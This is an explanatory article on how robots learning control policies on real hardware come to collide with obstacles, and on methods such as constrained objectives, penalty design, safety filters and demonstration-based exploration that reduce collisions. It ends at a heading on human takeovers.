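# Collisions when robots learn control policies on physical hardware, and methods for learning safely

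## How does a robot learn on real hardware, and what counts as a collision?

In robot learning, engineers derive a robot's controller from data instead of writing its rules by hand. The data can come from a simulator, from recordings of people doing the task, or from the robot's own attempts. A robot that learns from its own attempts on physical hardware has to try movements whose results nobody can yet predict, and some of those movements make it hit a table edge, a shelf, a person or its own body. Researchers in safe learning look for ways to make these collisions rarer and milder without stopping the robot from learning.

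A robot arm on a workbench has to reach past a cardboard box and lift the cup behind it.

### The vocabulary of robot learning

The *state* is everything about the arm and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including joint angles and speeds, the positions of the box and cup, the cup's weight, and the friction of the tabletop. The robot has no direct access to most of this. It receives an *observation* from its sensors, such as a camera image and joint encoder readings, and the box may well hide the cup from the camera. An *action* is the next command to the motors, such as a target position for the gripper a few millimetres from its current one. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) combines these in one mathematical object, the partially observable Markov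 decision process. "Markov" means the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and "partially observable" means the sensors reveal only part of that state.

After every action, a program computes a *reward*, for instance 1 while the cup is in the air and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes early rewards count for more. One attempt at the task is an *episode*. After each episode, someone does a *reset* by putting the cup back, straightening the box and returning the arm to its starting pose. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three physical robots, one of them an arm that finds and lifts a cube using greyscale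 camera images. Each of the arm's episodes lasts 250 steps, and a person resets the scene afterwards.

*Reinforcement learning* improves the policy by trial and error, looking for the one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the ways an episode can go. In the kind of algorithm that As and colleagues use, the robot runs its current policy with some randomness in the actions and stores every state, action, reward and next state. The algorithm uses these data to fit a second network, the critic, which predicts the return that follows a given action in a given state. It then shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted returns, and the robot tries the updated policy in the next episode. None of these steps refers to the box. If the reward counts only the lifted cup, a path through the box earns a low return only because the cup isn't lifted, and the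 arm may have to hit the box before its data show this.

*Imitation learning* replaces the reward with recorded examples. A person steers the arm around the box a few dozen times, and a training program adjusts the network until its actions match the person's. Each recording is a *demonstration*, and the person or planning program that supplies the actions is the *teacher*. The arm doesn't have to begin with random movements, so its first attempts are much safer, but it has no data on situations the recordings don't cover. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that researchers commonly take an initial policy from demonstrations and then refine it by reinforcement learning or further supervised training.

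### Why people still train on hardware

A simulated arm can hit a simulated box a million times without damaging anything, and current simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. One research group notes that most existing systems do all their learning offline, in a simulator or from a fixed set of demonstrations. But every simulator is an approximation, and the approximation tends to be poor where it matters for collisions.

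The worst simulation errors involve contact. Aljalbout and colleagues describe how real materials deform under pressure, how friction varies with sliding speed, and how two surfaces can alternate between sticking, slipping and separating. To stay fast, simulators replace all this with single points of contact, simplified friction laws, or springs and dampers. Other errors come from the robot itself. Links bend, joints have backlash (a little free play between the gears), and a battery under load delivers less voltage, so the motors produce less torque than the simulator assumes. Parts also wear, so a model that fits the robot this month may not fit it later. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of grasping with robot hands, points out that simulations often supply the exact position of every object, which no real camera does. A robot arm that clears a box by a centimetre in simulation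 may hit the real box with its elbow, because the position estimated from the camera is slightly wrong and the joints sag.

Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, measured the effect on a small four-legged robot. They trained 2,304 policies in simulation, picked ten that covered a range of simulated walking speeds, and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but the policy that was fastest in simulation came sixth on the hardware. The team had not varied the simulator's physics during training, so the result shows the gap without this common remedy. In *Physical Atari* (2026), the experimenters swapped the robot's body for a second, nominally identical one after six hours of learning, and found that even such small differences can measurably change performance, so a simulator would have to match one particular robot to close the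 gap completely.

Training on the robot itself avoids the mismatch and is practical for simple tasks. The robot of Lupu and colleagues learned to walk from scratch in about an hour, in all five trials with each of two algorithms. The team shortened the opening phase of random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because random actions could damage the robot, and a leg still broke during one run. However, As and colleagues consider learning from scratch on a real system likely to be highly unsafe and slow, and they recommend starting in simulation and continuing on hardware. Both can be right, because the walking robot was an easier case than an arm beside a box. It weighs 1.2 kg, was designed with large motors and with joints that cannot make its limbs hit each other, and only had to walk back and forth inside a small circle.

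### Contact that the task needs, and contact that it does not

The arm must touch the cup to lift it, so banning all contact would make the task impossible. Zhang and colleagues call a task contact-rich when success requires sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend on each other, as in grinding a surface or pushing a peg into a hole. Their definition excludes obstacle avoidance because the robot can finish without touching the obstacles. Here, a collision is contact the task does not require, such as the elbow brushing the box, the gripper striking the table, or the lifted cup hitting the box on the way back.

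The same touch can be acceptable at one moment and a collision at the next. The controller in *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) therefore has two modes. In "engage" mode, the tool may touch its surroundings. In "protective" mode, used for carrying things from place to place, neither the tool nor the arm may touch the surroundings. Other systems sort contacts after they occur. The processing chain in *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) detects a touch and can then classify it as intentional or unintentional.

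Required contact can also do harm, as when a gripper crushes the cup it is meant to hold. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues define safety through limits on the size of the force, how quickly it rises, and the impulse, which is force accumulated over the time of contact. For an obstacle such as a box, a yes-or-no test is simpler, with a violation occurring when the arm touches it.

That test comes too late to serve as a warning. An arm that moves at one metre per second and can brake at five metres per second squared needs ten centimetres to stop. If it is five centimetres from the box and heading straight for it, it has touched nothing yet, but braking can no longer prevent the impact. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes safe states from *viable* ones. A state is viable if some policy exists that would,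 with high probability, keep the robot out of failure for a set number of further steps. Safety critics (learned functions that estimate the chance of a later violation) and safety filters (layers that replace dangerous commands before they reach the motors) are both meant to work while the robot can still avoid failure.

### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

Suppose the arm trains for 500 episodes, hits the box in 200 of them, and from then on reaches the cup cleanly every time. The finished policy is safe even though the training was not. Eisele and colleagues use the term *training-time safety* for keeping failures down during learning, as opposed to enforcing safety only when the finished policy goes into use. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) want formal guarantees for both periods. They include the learning period because failures there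 break expensive hardware and because safety constraints can help the learning converge.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the idea into a checkable condition by requiring every policy the robot executes during learning, not just the final one, to respect the safety limit. This is demanding because the earliest policies are based on the least data. Safe training also does not imply safe use. An arm under close supervision may finish training without a collision, then hit the box when someone places it ten centimetres further to the left.

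### How strict is the limit?

An engineer can discourage collisions by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Its size is hard to choose because the reward for reaching the cup outweighs a small penalty, while a large one can teach the arm to stay still. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues at Caltech found in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a well-chosen penalty worked about as well as their own method on a humanoid's squatting motion. However, the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they had no clear way to pick it beforehand.

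The *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the two concerns apart. Beside the reward it has a separate cost, for example 1 for each step in which the arm touches the box and 0 otherwise, and a limit that applies to the cost. For a robot among obstacles a natural version is:

maximise the expected return, subject to P(collision at any step of the episode) ≤ δ

Here δ is a probability that the engineer chooses, such as 0.05. Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three levels, from weakest to strongest: penalties and limits on average cost, limits on probability such as this one, and hard rules that hold at every step.

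Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a numerical example that shows how the levels differ. The budget is an average cost of 25 per episode. Out of 100 episodes, 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100 each, so the average is 10, which is within the budget. For the arm, this would mean 90 reaches without a collision and 10 in which it pushes against the box for 100 steps.

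| Requirement | Limit | This policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 contact steps per episode | 10 | Met |
| Probability | Collision in 5% of episodes | 10% | Broken |
| Every step | No contact at all | Contact in 1,000 steps | Broken |

The policy stays well inside its average budget and drives the arm into the box on every tenth reach.

Trained policies show the same pattern, though less clearly. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard safe-learning algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. They ran 100 episodes per trained policy and averaged the cost of the ten worst, which came to between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes, so the figures reflect both high average costs and unusually bad episodes. The clear example is an algorithm called constrained policy optimization. On one task its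 average cost was 19, within the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also earned only about a ninth of the best algorithm's return, so its poor performance did not make it safe.

A small enough average budget does limit the probability of a collision. Every episode with a collision contains at least one violating step, so

P(at least one violation) ≤ expected number of violating steps

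Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how earlier work used this inequality to replace a probability limit, which is hard to optimise directly, with a limit on a sum. To guarantee a collision in at most 5% of episodes, the budget has to be 0.05 violating steps per episode. A budget of 25 guarantees nothing about the probability. The replacement is conservative, so it can reject a policy that meets the probability limit. For example, a policy that touches the box in one episode out of 100, and leans on it for 100 steps, collides in only 1% of episodes but averages one violating step per episode, which is 20 times the budget.

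Mestres and colleagues found that a cost recording only whether the whole episode was free of collisions tended to stall learning, possibly because it carries so little information. They trained with a smoothed cost computed at each step instead. A small drone that learned this way in simulation then avoided approaching obstacles in real flight. Their theory bounds the constraint violation throughout training with high probability, but the experiments did not meet some of its conditions, including the required number of trial runs per update.

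A probability limit also needs a stated period. Brunke and colleagues set theirs for each step, while Mestres and colleagues set theirs for a whole episode. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a collision, a 500-step episode has about a 39% chance of ending in one. A 1% chance per episode gives a 95% chance of at least one collision over 300 independent training episodes.

Only the every-step rule excludes collisions outright, but it also requires the most knowledge. If random disturbances have no upper limit, a large enough push can make any controller fail, which is why Eisele and colleagues limit their definition of viability to a finite number of steps and a high probability. Guaranteeing that the arm never collides requires firm bounds on how far off the camera's estimate of the box can be, how strongly something might jolt the arm, and how quickly the motors can stop it.

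## Why do learning robots hit obstacles while they explore?

At the start of training, nobody knows the robot and its surroundings well enough to rule out collisions, and the robot has to move to collect the missing data. Brunke and colleagues divide a robot's dynamics into a known part and an unknown part, such as the mass distribution of a load it has just picked up, which must be learned from data. The robot acts partly on guesses until it has collected enough data.

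### Random actions

A robot has to try a movement before its learning algorithm can measure whether that movement works better than the current one. The simplest way to make the robot try new movements is to add randomness to its actions. In *ε-greedy* exploration, the robot usually takes the action with the highest predicted return but, with a small probability ε, takes a random one. For continuous commands such as gripper positions, the program typically adds Gaussian noise, a random number drawn from a bell curve, to each command. Soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, includes randomness in its training objective, so training favours the most random policy that still does the task.

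This noise doesn't depend on where the box is, and it can add up. Suppose each command shifts the gripper by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 mm, and nothing corrects the drift. After 100 commands, the standard deviation of the gripper's position is 5 mm × √100 = 5 cm. A good policy limits the drift by steering back towards the cup, but an untrained one doesn't do this reliably.

García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that ε-greedy exploration can crash a helicopter constantly if random actions are frequent. Their own method starts from a safe but mediocre controller and adds small amounts of Gaussian noise. With no noise, the robot stays on the controller's safe paths and never improves. Large amounts of noise lead to more new paths but also more damage, so the choice of noise level determines how much risk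 the robot takes. They also point out that in purely random exploration, the robot has to visit a bad state before the algorithm can label it as bad.

Rare accidents become likely over a long session. Suppose a robot receives ten commands a second and the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000 at each step. In two hours it takes 72,000 steps, so the expected number of collisions is about 7. If the steps are independent, the chance of a session without collisions is about 0.07%. Raising that chance to 95% would require reducing the risk per step to about 1 in 1.4 million. Confirming that rate experimentally, with 95% confidence, would take nearly 120 hours of running without a collision.

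### Confident mistakes and outdated data

A half-trained policy can still be unsafe with the noise switched off. Training shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted returns, which come from a network called the critic. Early predictions have large errors, and the highest prediction is likely to be too high. If ten movements are equally good, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten predictions is about 1.5 too high on average. For the arm, the overrated movement may be a straight line through the box, because the critic has data only from free space and extrapolates. The policy's output does not show that this movement is a guess. The arm repeats it until the data include enough collisions to lower the prediction. A policy copied from demonstrations can fail in a similar way once small errors have led the robot into situations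 that were not recorded.

A robot that plans with a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and command, can also crash because of a wrong prediction, even if it plans carefully. The model is least accurate at first, when it has the least data, and it can stay inaccurate near obstacles for as long as the robot avoids them.

Data can also go out of date. If someone moves a box ten centimetres halfway through training, the stored attempts still show a free path where the box now stands. Smaller changes matter in precise work. In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues, 2020), an arm learned to fit a metal ring onto a bolt. The ring could shift slightly in the gripper, and the team suggests this explains drops in performance during training.

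A policy can still hit obstacles after training. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a drone policy only among stationary obstacles. In simulation, it succeeded in 96% of test flights among stationary obstacles at 5 m/s, but in only 64% of 100 trials among dense moving ones. Most failures among moving obstacles occurred when one approached from outside the camera's view. The drone had no collisions in ten real flights against an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s, but that test was much easier.

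### The mistake comes before the contact

An arm moves straight towards the box at 1 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s², and 0.1 s passes between the decision to brake and the start of braking. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 1 × 0.1 + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.35 m

If the controller decides to brake when the arm is 30 cm from the box, five centimetres too late, the arm still hits the box at about 0.45 m/s. Halving the speed cuts the stopping distance from 35 cm to 11 cm, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. An error in the dynamics model can also cause a collision. If a heavy cup reduces the arm's braking to 1.5 m/s², the arm needs 43 cm to stop, and a controller that still decides to brake at 35 cm drives it into the box at 0.5 m/s.

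Within those 35 cm, the arm is already in an *inevitable collision state* unless it can swerve. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines this as a state from which every path the vehicle can follow eventually leads into forbidden territory. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) work with the complementary set, the *viability kernel*, which contains the states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. This is a stricter sense of "viable" than Eisele and colleagues use. Once a robot leaves the kernel, it fails within a finite time, whatever it does.

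The delay between mistake and contact also makes learning harder. An arm that doesn't brake reaches the box 0.35 s after passing the last safe point. At ten commands a second, three more commands follow, and none of them can prevent the collision. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), a study of simulated navigation, the algorithm records the collision penalty at the step where contact happens and ignores any later reward, so later successes do not dilute the penalty. But by that step, the robot may no longer have been able to avoid the collision. In ordinary one-step learning, the critic corrects its value for an action using its prediction for the next state, so the effect of the penalty spreads backwards one command at a time. The arm may have to approach the box fast several times before the critic lowers the value of the command that caused the crash.

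The simulation method in *SEA-Nav* (2026), a system for four-legged robots in cluttered spaces, shortens this process. After a simulated collision, the program can return the robot to its state about two seconds before contact and let it try again to avoid the obstacle. A real robot cannot undo a collision, and may be unable to continue after one. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in a tight space, a bump can push a car-like robot into a position from which it cannot recover.

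### What a penalty can teach, and when

A penalty that applies only on contact gives the robot no information until its first collision. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) note in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* that the size of the penalty is also hard to choose, because a failed run often ends early and leaves few or corrupted measurements. They therefore use a statistical model that can learn from the full measurements of successful runs and from failed runs where only the failure is recorded.

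In a force-control study, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues measured how much a penalty for breaking safety limits helps. They used a rigid, position-controlled arm, a common type in industry. Its ordinary controller drives the joints to the commanded positions and treats contact as a disturbance to overcome, so a small misalignment can produce a large force. Because the task required contact, the team counted a collision only when the force exceeded a set limit, and a collision ended the episode. The reward included 200 for completing the task and, in the penalised version, −10 for breaking a safety limit.

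In simulation, the arm learned to push a peg into a hole with 1 mm of clearance. The team compared eight versions of the policy, which differed in how many values they set at each step and which force controller they used. A *parallel* controller combines separate corrections for position and force, while an *admittance* controller makes the arm yield to contact like a mass on a damped spring. The team trained each version three times with the penalty and three times without it. The table gives the average number of collisions per session.

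| Controller and number of values the policy sets | No penalty | Penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, 19 | 392 | 183 | −53% |
| Parallel, 9 | 369 | 187 | −49% |
| Parallel, 14 | 206 | 121 | −41% |
| Parallel, 24 | 337 | 219 | −35% |
| Admittance, 13 (mostly position gains) | 462 | 300 | −35% |
| Admittance, 8 | 455 | 326 | −28% |
| Admittance, 13 (mostly stiffness values) | 408 | 350 | −14% |
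| Admittance, 18 | 457 | 451 | −1% |

The penalty reduced total collisions across the eight versions by about 31%. It also sped up learning. One admittance version reached a return of 100 after about 12,000 steps with the penalty and about 20,000 without it. Collisions were still common, with even the best version averaging more than two a minute over a session of about 50 minutes. The choice of controller mattered as much as the penalty. The 14-value parallel version without a penalty had fewer collisions than any admittance version with one.

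The team then trained the two best versions on a real arm, always with the penalty. Each session had 20,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of motion. On the ring task, with 0.2 mm of clearance, the parallel version averaged 45 collisions per session and the admittance version 34. On a second task, fitting a peg into a pulley with 0.05 mm of clearance, the averages were 26 and 4. The pulley's centre was slightly flexible, which softened the contact. Because no real session left out the penalty, we can't tell how many collisions it prevented. A fail-safe program blocked commands that were too fast or impossible to reach, but it could check the force limit only after contact.

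### Crashing on purpose

If a robot can learn from collisions and withstand them, it might collect data from as many as possible. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) did this with a small hobby drone in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*. They argued that recordings of human pilots contain almost no examples of what to avoid, because people rarely crash into avoidable obstacles, and that simulators of the time looked too unlike real cluttered rooms.

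The drone took off, chose a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. Its accelerometer registered the impact, and a program that tracked its position from camera images guided it back to the start to try again. In 40 flight hours across 20 indoor environments, the team recorded 11,500 collisions, about one every 12.5 seconds. A hull that was cheap to replace protected the rotors. The team later let a partly trained policy fly the drone, which then crashed in the situations the policy still handled badly.

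A program labelled the first images of each flight as safe to continue and the last images before impact as unsafe, and discarded the rest. The drone may still have had time to turn when it took some of the unsafe images. A neural network learned from the labelled images to predict whether flying straight ahead was safe. In later flights, the network assessed the whole camera image and its left and right parts separately, and the drone turned towards the side rated safer.

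The team flew the drone five times in each of six environments, two of which it had seen during training. Depending on the environment, it flew an average of 22 to 115 metres before a run ended, usually in a collision. A method that estimated distances from the camera image averaged 3 to 26 metres. People flying by the same camera image went further in four environments, but the drone went further on its own in a plain hallway and in one full of chairs. The distance-estimation method had trouble with glass and bare walls, which the drone had often hit during training.

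Crashing 11,500 times would be impractical with an industrial arm, and drone researchers also looked for less expensive ways to collect data. *NAVREN-RL* (2018) trained a drone in real rooms using "virtual crashes", which ended an episode when the drone came too close to an obstacle. The drone then reversed until it had enough room to start again. A small set of flights by a human expert gave the policy its starting point.

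In recent drone studies, most crashes during training happen in simulation. Zhang and colleagues trained 1,000 simulated drones at once for high-speed flight. The resulting system, which included a safety filter, then flew real indoor courses at 3, 5 and 7 m/s, with ten trials for each combination of speed and clutter. Its lowest success rate was 80%. A policy trained for *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) reached its goal without touching anything in 14 of 17 real flights. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports outdoor flights with a drone of over 7 kg whose policy was trained entirely in simulation on a 0.7 kg model. These drones still sometimes crashed in real tests, but their policies learned without thousands of real crashes.

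### Would a larger penalty solve the problem?

Massiani and colleagues proved that, in systems without random disturbances, any large enough finite penalty for failure makes the optimal controller avoid failure wherever it is avoidable. They also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods did better than constrained policy optimization, an algorithm designed for explicit safety limits.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) shows how to estimate the size. Let the reward at each step lie between r_min and r_max, and let the robot receive −C at every step after a failure. Suppose an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps. The best the robot can then do is to collect r_max for H steps and −C from then on. A robot that stays safe collects at least r_min forever. With the discount factor γ, the safe choice is better whenever

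C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Discounting shrinks later penalties, so the collision penalty C must be larger when the crash comes long after the decision that makes it unavoidable. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, C must exceed about 0.03 if that decision comes three steps before impact. If it comes 100 steps before, C must exceed 1.7, more than 50 times as much.

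If the penalty for crashing is too small, crashing can be the best option. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give an example with four states in which every step carries a penalty of 1. Reaching the goal incurs a total penalty of 2, and entering the unsafe state incurs 1, so the optimal policy heads for the unsafe state until the penalty there exceeds 2. A similar incentive may explain a result in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated study of an arm among pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, a policy without an extra penalty for approaching the pillars ended up colliding in 100% of training episodes. The policy lost reward at every step away from the goal, so an early crash would have stopped the losses. For the main experiment, the researchers let the gripper pass through the pillars,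 which is possible only in simulation, and gave it a penalty of 0.2 per step for doing so.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that leads to a safe policy from how long an episode can last and how much the robot's actions affect whether it ends safely. The required penalty grows without limit as the outcome depends more on chance and less on the robot's actions. Their algorithm estimates the penalty during training from the rewards and predicted returns so far, and in uncertain environments it raises the penalty as the robot enters unsafe states. In a small grid world with lava, low penalties led to unsafe policies and high ones made training take longer.

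All these guarantees apply to the optimal policy, which the robot has only after learning, if at all. Massiani and colleagues say their work does not address safety during learning, and they warn that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems. Zhang and colleagues capped the safety penalty for their drone because unlimited penalties would have destabilised the critic.

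A large penalty can also teach a robot to do nothing. Before the arm can lift the cup reliably, nearly every approach risks a collision and few earn a reward, so staying still has the higher return. Engineers often reward the robot for moving to prevent this. The dead-end study subtracts 100 for a minor collision and 500 for a crash but adds a small reward for any speed. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), a two-legged robot learning to walk through a maze receives a small bonus for each step of forward motion. The penalty for touching a wall is only 0.5, which equals the reward for a small advance along the route. According to that study, a much stronger penalty would keep the robot from learning to pass through gaps, while a weaker one would let it slide along the walls.

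How the penalty varies with the situation can matter more than its size. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the drone's penalty depends on both its distance from an obstacle and its speed of approach, so the penalty can apply before contact. In simulation at 5 m/s, it raised the success rate from 68% to 94%. In another comparison, it gave 92.5% success, against 87% for a simpler rule that treated coming within 0.4 m of an obstacle, twice the usual margin, as a collision. The simpler rule was meant to keep drones further from obstacles, but they flew slightly closer on average. The wide margin also closed off narrow passages. But at 9 m/s, the speed-dependent penalty lowered success from 44% to 37%, because small command errors had large effects at that speed.

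Another compromise is to discourage collisions more strongly as training proceeds. Early in training, *SEA-Nav* often lets an episode continue after a collision so that the robot can learn to reach its goal. Later, it ends episodes on collision more often. This order suits a simulator, where collisions cause no damage, but on hardware it would allow the most collisions when the policy is at its worst.

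Engineers can also restrict the commands directly. One existing safety layer scales down the part of a command perpendicular to a boundary, such as the face of the box. It does this even when the arm is moving away from the box, so an arm that has come close has trouble leaving, and learning slows down. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modifies the layer so that it scales down only commands that would bring the robot closer to the boundary.

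The team tested this on two simulated air-hockey arms and a simulated drone, with 15 training runs for each experiment. The robots learned faster than with the original layer in all the tasks and often performed better at the end. Violations stayed close to zero. They were generally no more frequent than with the original layer, except early in training, when the looser rule allowed more movement. An ordinary learning algorithm without the layer failed to learn the task on the more complex arm, so a well-designed restriction can help exploration as well as hinder it. The protection depends on an accurate model of the robot and its limits. Magliano and colleagues note that faster strokes in the air-hockey task may cause small violations because their model leaves out the motor torques and the low-level controller.

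## How far do demonstrations and human takeovers keep a robot clear of obstacles?

Demonstrations let the robot skip much of the random movement that learning otherwise starts with. How much they protect it near an obstacle depends on how the training program uses them.

The program can use recorded demonstrations to train a starting policy. It can also keep them in memory and mix them into every training update, so the critic has examples of success from the start. Both uses speed up learning, but neither limits where the robot may go. To add a limit, the program can let the robot try only small variations on the demonstrated path, or treat the recorded states as safe and keep the robot near them. The demonstrations can also come from a planner or an older controller. Some teams add recordings of deliberate collisions.

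### How copying errors build up

Suppose a policy trained on human demonstrations gives a wrong command only once in 1,000 steps on the demonstrated path. That command moves the gripper slightly off the path, where the policy has less training data. The next command is then more likely to be wrong, which can move the gripper further away. This *compounding error* results from distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it controls the robot.

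In the worst case the policy never finds its way back, so an error at one step spoils all the remaining steps. If the error rate on the path is ε and the task has T steps, then

expected number of wrong steps ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

With ε = 0.001, the bound quadruples from about 5 wrong steps for a task of 100 steps to about 20 for a task of 200. A policy that recovered at once from every mistake would average 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps for the same tasks. The chance of leaving the path grows more slowly, from about 10% for 100 steps to 18% for 200. If the path runs so close to the box that any departure ends in a collision, those percentages are also the collision rates.

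García and Fernández ran into this problem with a simulated helicopter that had to hover in wind. They recorded 600,000 pairs of state and command from 100 episodes flown by an existing controller. Their copy of the controller looked up the nearest recorded state and repeated its command, and it crashed the helicopter continuously. They explain that small differences from the correct command add up over an episode, until the helicopter is far from any recorded state. The same method worked for parking a simulated car but mostly failed at balancing a pole on a cart, where an episode lasts 10,000 steps. This fits the idea that long tasks suffer more, although the three tasks also differ in difficulty.

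More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to copy people flipping an object in a pan. The policy succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

*DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, collects data in the places where the copy goes wrong. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced it in 2011. It works like this:

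1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which command would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the policy and go back to step 2.

If the arm tends to drift to the left, the data soon include states on the left and the commands that lead back. The number of wrong steps then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square, as long as the expert could recover easily from any single mistake. This condition can fail near an obstacle, because once the arm is closer to the box than its stopping distance, even the best command from the expert can't prevent a collision.

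DAgger also has a more basic safety problem, because in step 2 an unfinished policy controls the real robot. The expert's commands are only recorded as training data, so the arm can hit the box while the expert is showing how to avoid it. The original algorithm can replace some of the policy's commands with the expert's in the early rounds, which reduces the risk of collision but doesn't remove it. In a later variant, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the expert watches the robot and takes over when the policy does badly, and the policy learns from these corrections.

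García and Fernández repaired their helicopter copy in much the same way, with the old controller acting as supervisor. Whenever the copy reached a state unlike any in its memory, the controller took over, and the program stored the state and the controller's action as a pair. The memory could hold at most 49,735 pairs, less than a tenth of the number used in the earlier failed attempt, yet this copy flew nearly as well as the controller. In the parking and pole tasks, there were no failures during the entire copying phase.

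### Small steps away from a safe controller

García and Fernández improve the copy by adding noise to its commands, and a *risk function* decides where the robot may do this:

risk(s) = 0 if the nearest stored state is closer to s than θ, and 1 otherwise

The threshold θ is the average distance between consecutive states when the old controller runs. In a familiar state, where the risk is 0, the robot executes the stored command plus a little Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In an unfamiliar state, the old controller takes over until the robot returns to familiar states.

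The program updates its memory after an episode only if the total reward came within 5% of the best so far. This keeps most episodes that end in a crash from becoming examples to copy. For each familiar state in a good episode, the program computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, γ the discount factor and V the estimated return from a state. If δ is positive, the noisy command turned out better than expected and replaces the stored one. The program also stores the unfamiliar states with the commands the controller gave there, so the familiar region grows outwards a little at a time. When the memory is full, the least-used entries go.

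In the parking task, a simulated car had to get past an obstacle and into a garage. The steering command ranged from −1 to 1. The table shows the number of collisions in 500 trials, averaged over ten runs for each noise level.

| Exploration noise σ | Collisions in 500 trials | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No improvement on the copy |
| 0.0009 | 0 | Slight improvement |
| 0.09 | 78.8 | Highest total reward |
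| 0.9 | Far more | Lower reward than at 0.09 |

The best-performing setting had a collision in about one trial in six, partly because of the route the car took. The old controller took the long way around the obstacle. With more noise, the car first found a shorter path on the same side, which passed closer to the obstacle, and later switched to an even shorter one on the other side. The same trade-off applies to the arm, since the quickest way to the cup also runs close to the box.

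The protection also depended on the steering staying as accurate as it was during the copying phase. When the team tripled the random error in the steering, the copied policy hit the wall repeatedly, even with no exploration noise. Worn joints could have a similar effect on a real arm.

The risk function also has a gap, because it measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. If the demonstrator passed within a centimetre of the box, the function treats the arm as safe there, though a small amount of noise may be enough to cause a collision. Something similar happened in the pole task, where some familiar states were close to failure at the start, and 52% of the failures at a high noise level came in the first third of training. Later the familiar region shrank towards the upright position, and failures became rarer. The method also assumes that the old controller can recover from wherever the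 robot has strayed, which gets harder as speed increases. Finally, it needs a sensible way to measure the distance between states, which is easy for a car with two coordinates and an angle but hard for camera images, where a change of lighting can alter more pixels than a centimetre of movement.

A planner can apply a similar limit before the robot moves. *SAVED* (Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations) uses a learned dynamics model and model predictive control, so the robot plans a short trajectory, executes the first action and plans again. The program marks out a region around states that have already led to success, starting with those in the demonstrations. It then looks for plans whose predicted final state is very likely to lie inside that region. It treats obstacles as a separate constraint and checks each plan against them by predicting several possible outcomes.

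The arm may leave the demonstrated path in the middle of a plan, for instance to cut a corner, as long as the plan ends in the region from which past attempts have finished the task. Each new success enlarges this region. The demonstrations can be slow and clumsy because they only have to succeed. But the protection depends on how accurately the model predicts the few steps in each plan, and the region is out of date as soon as someone moves the box.

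### A person with a hand on the controls

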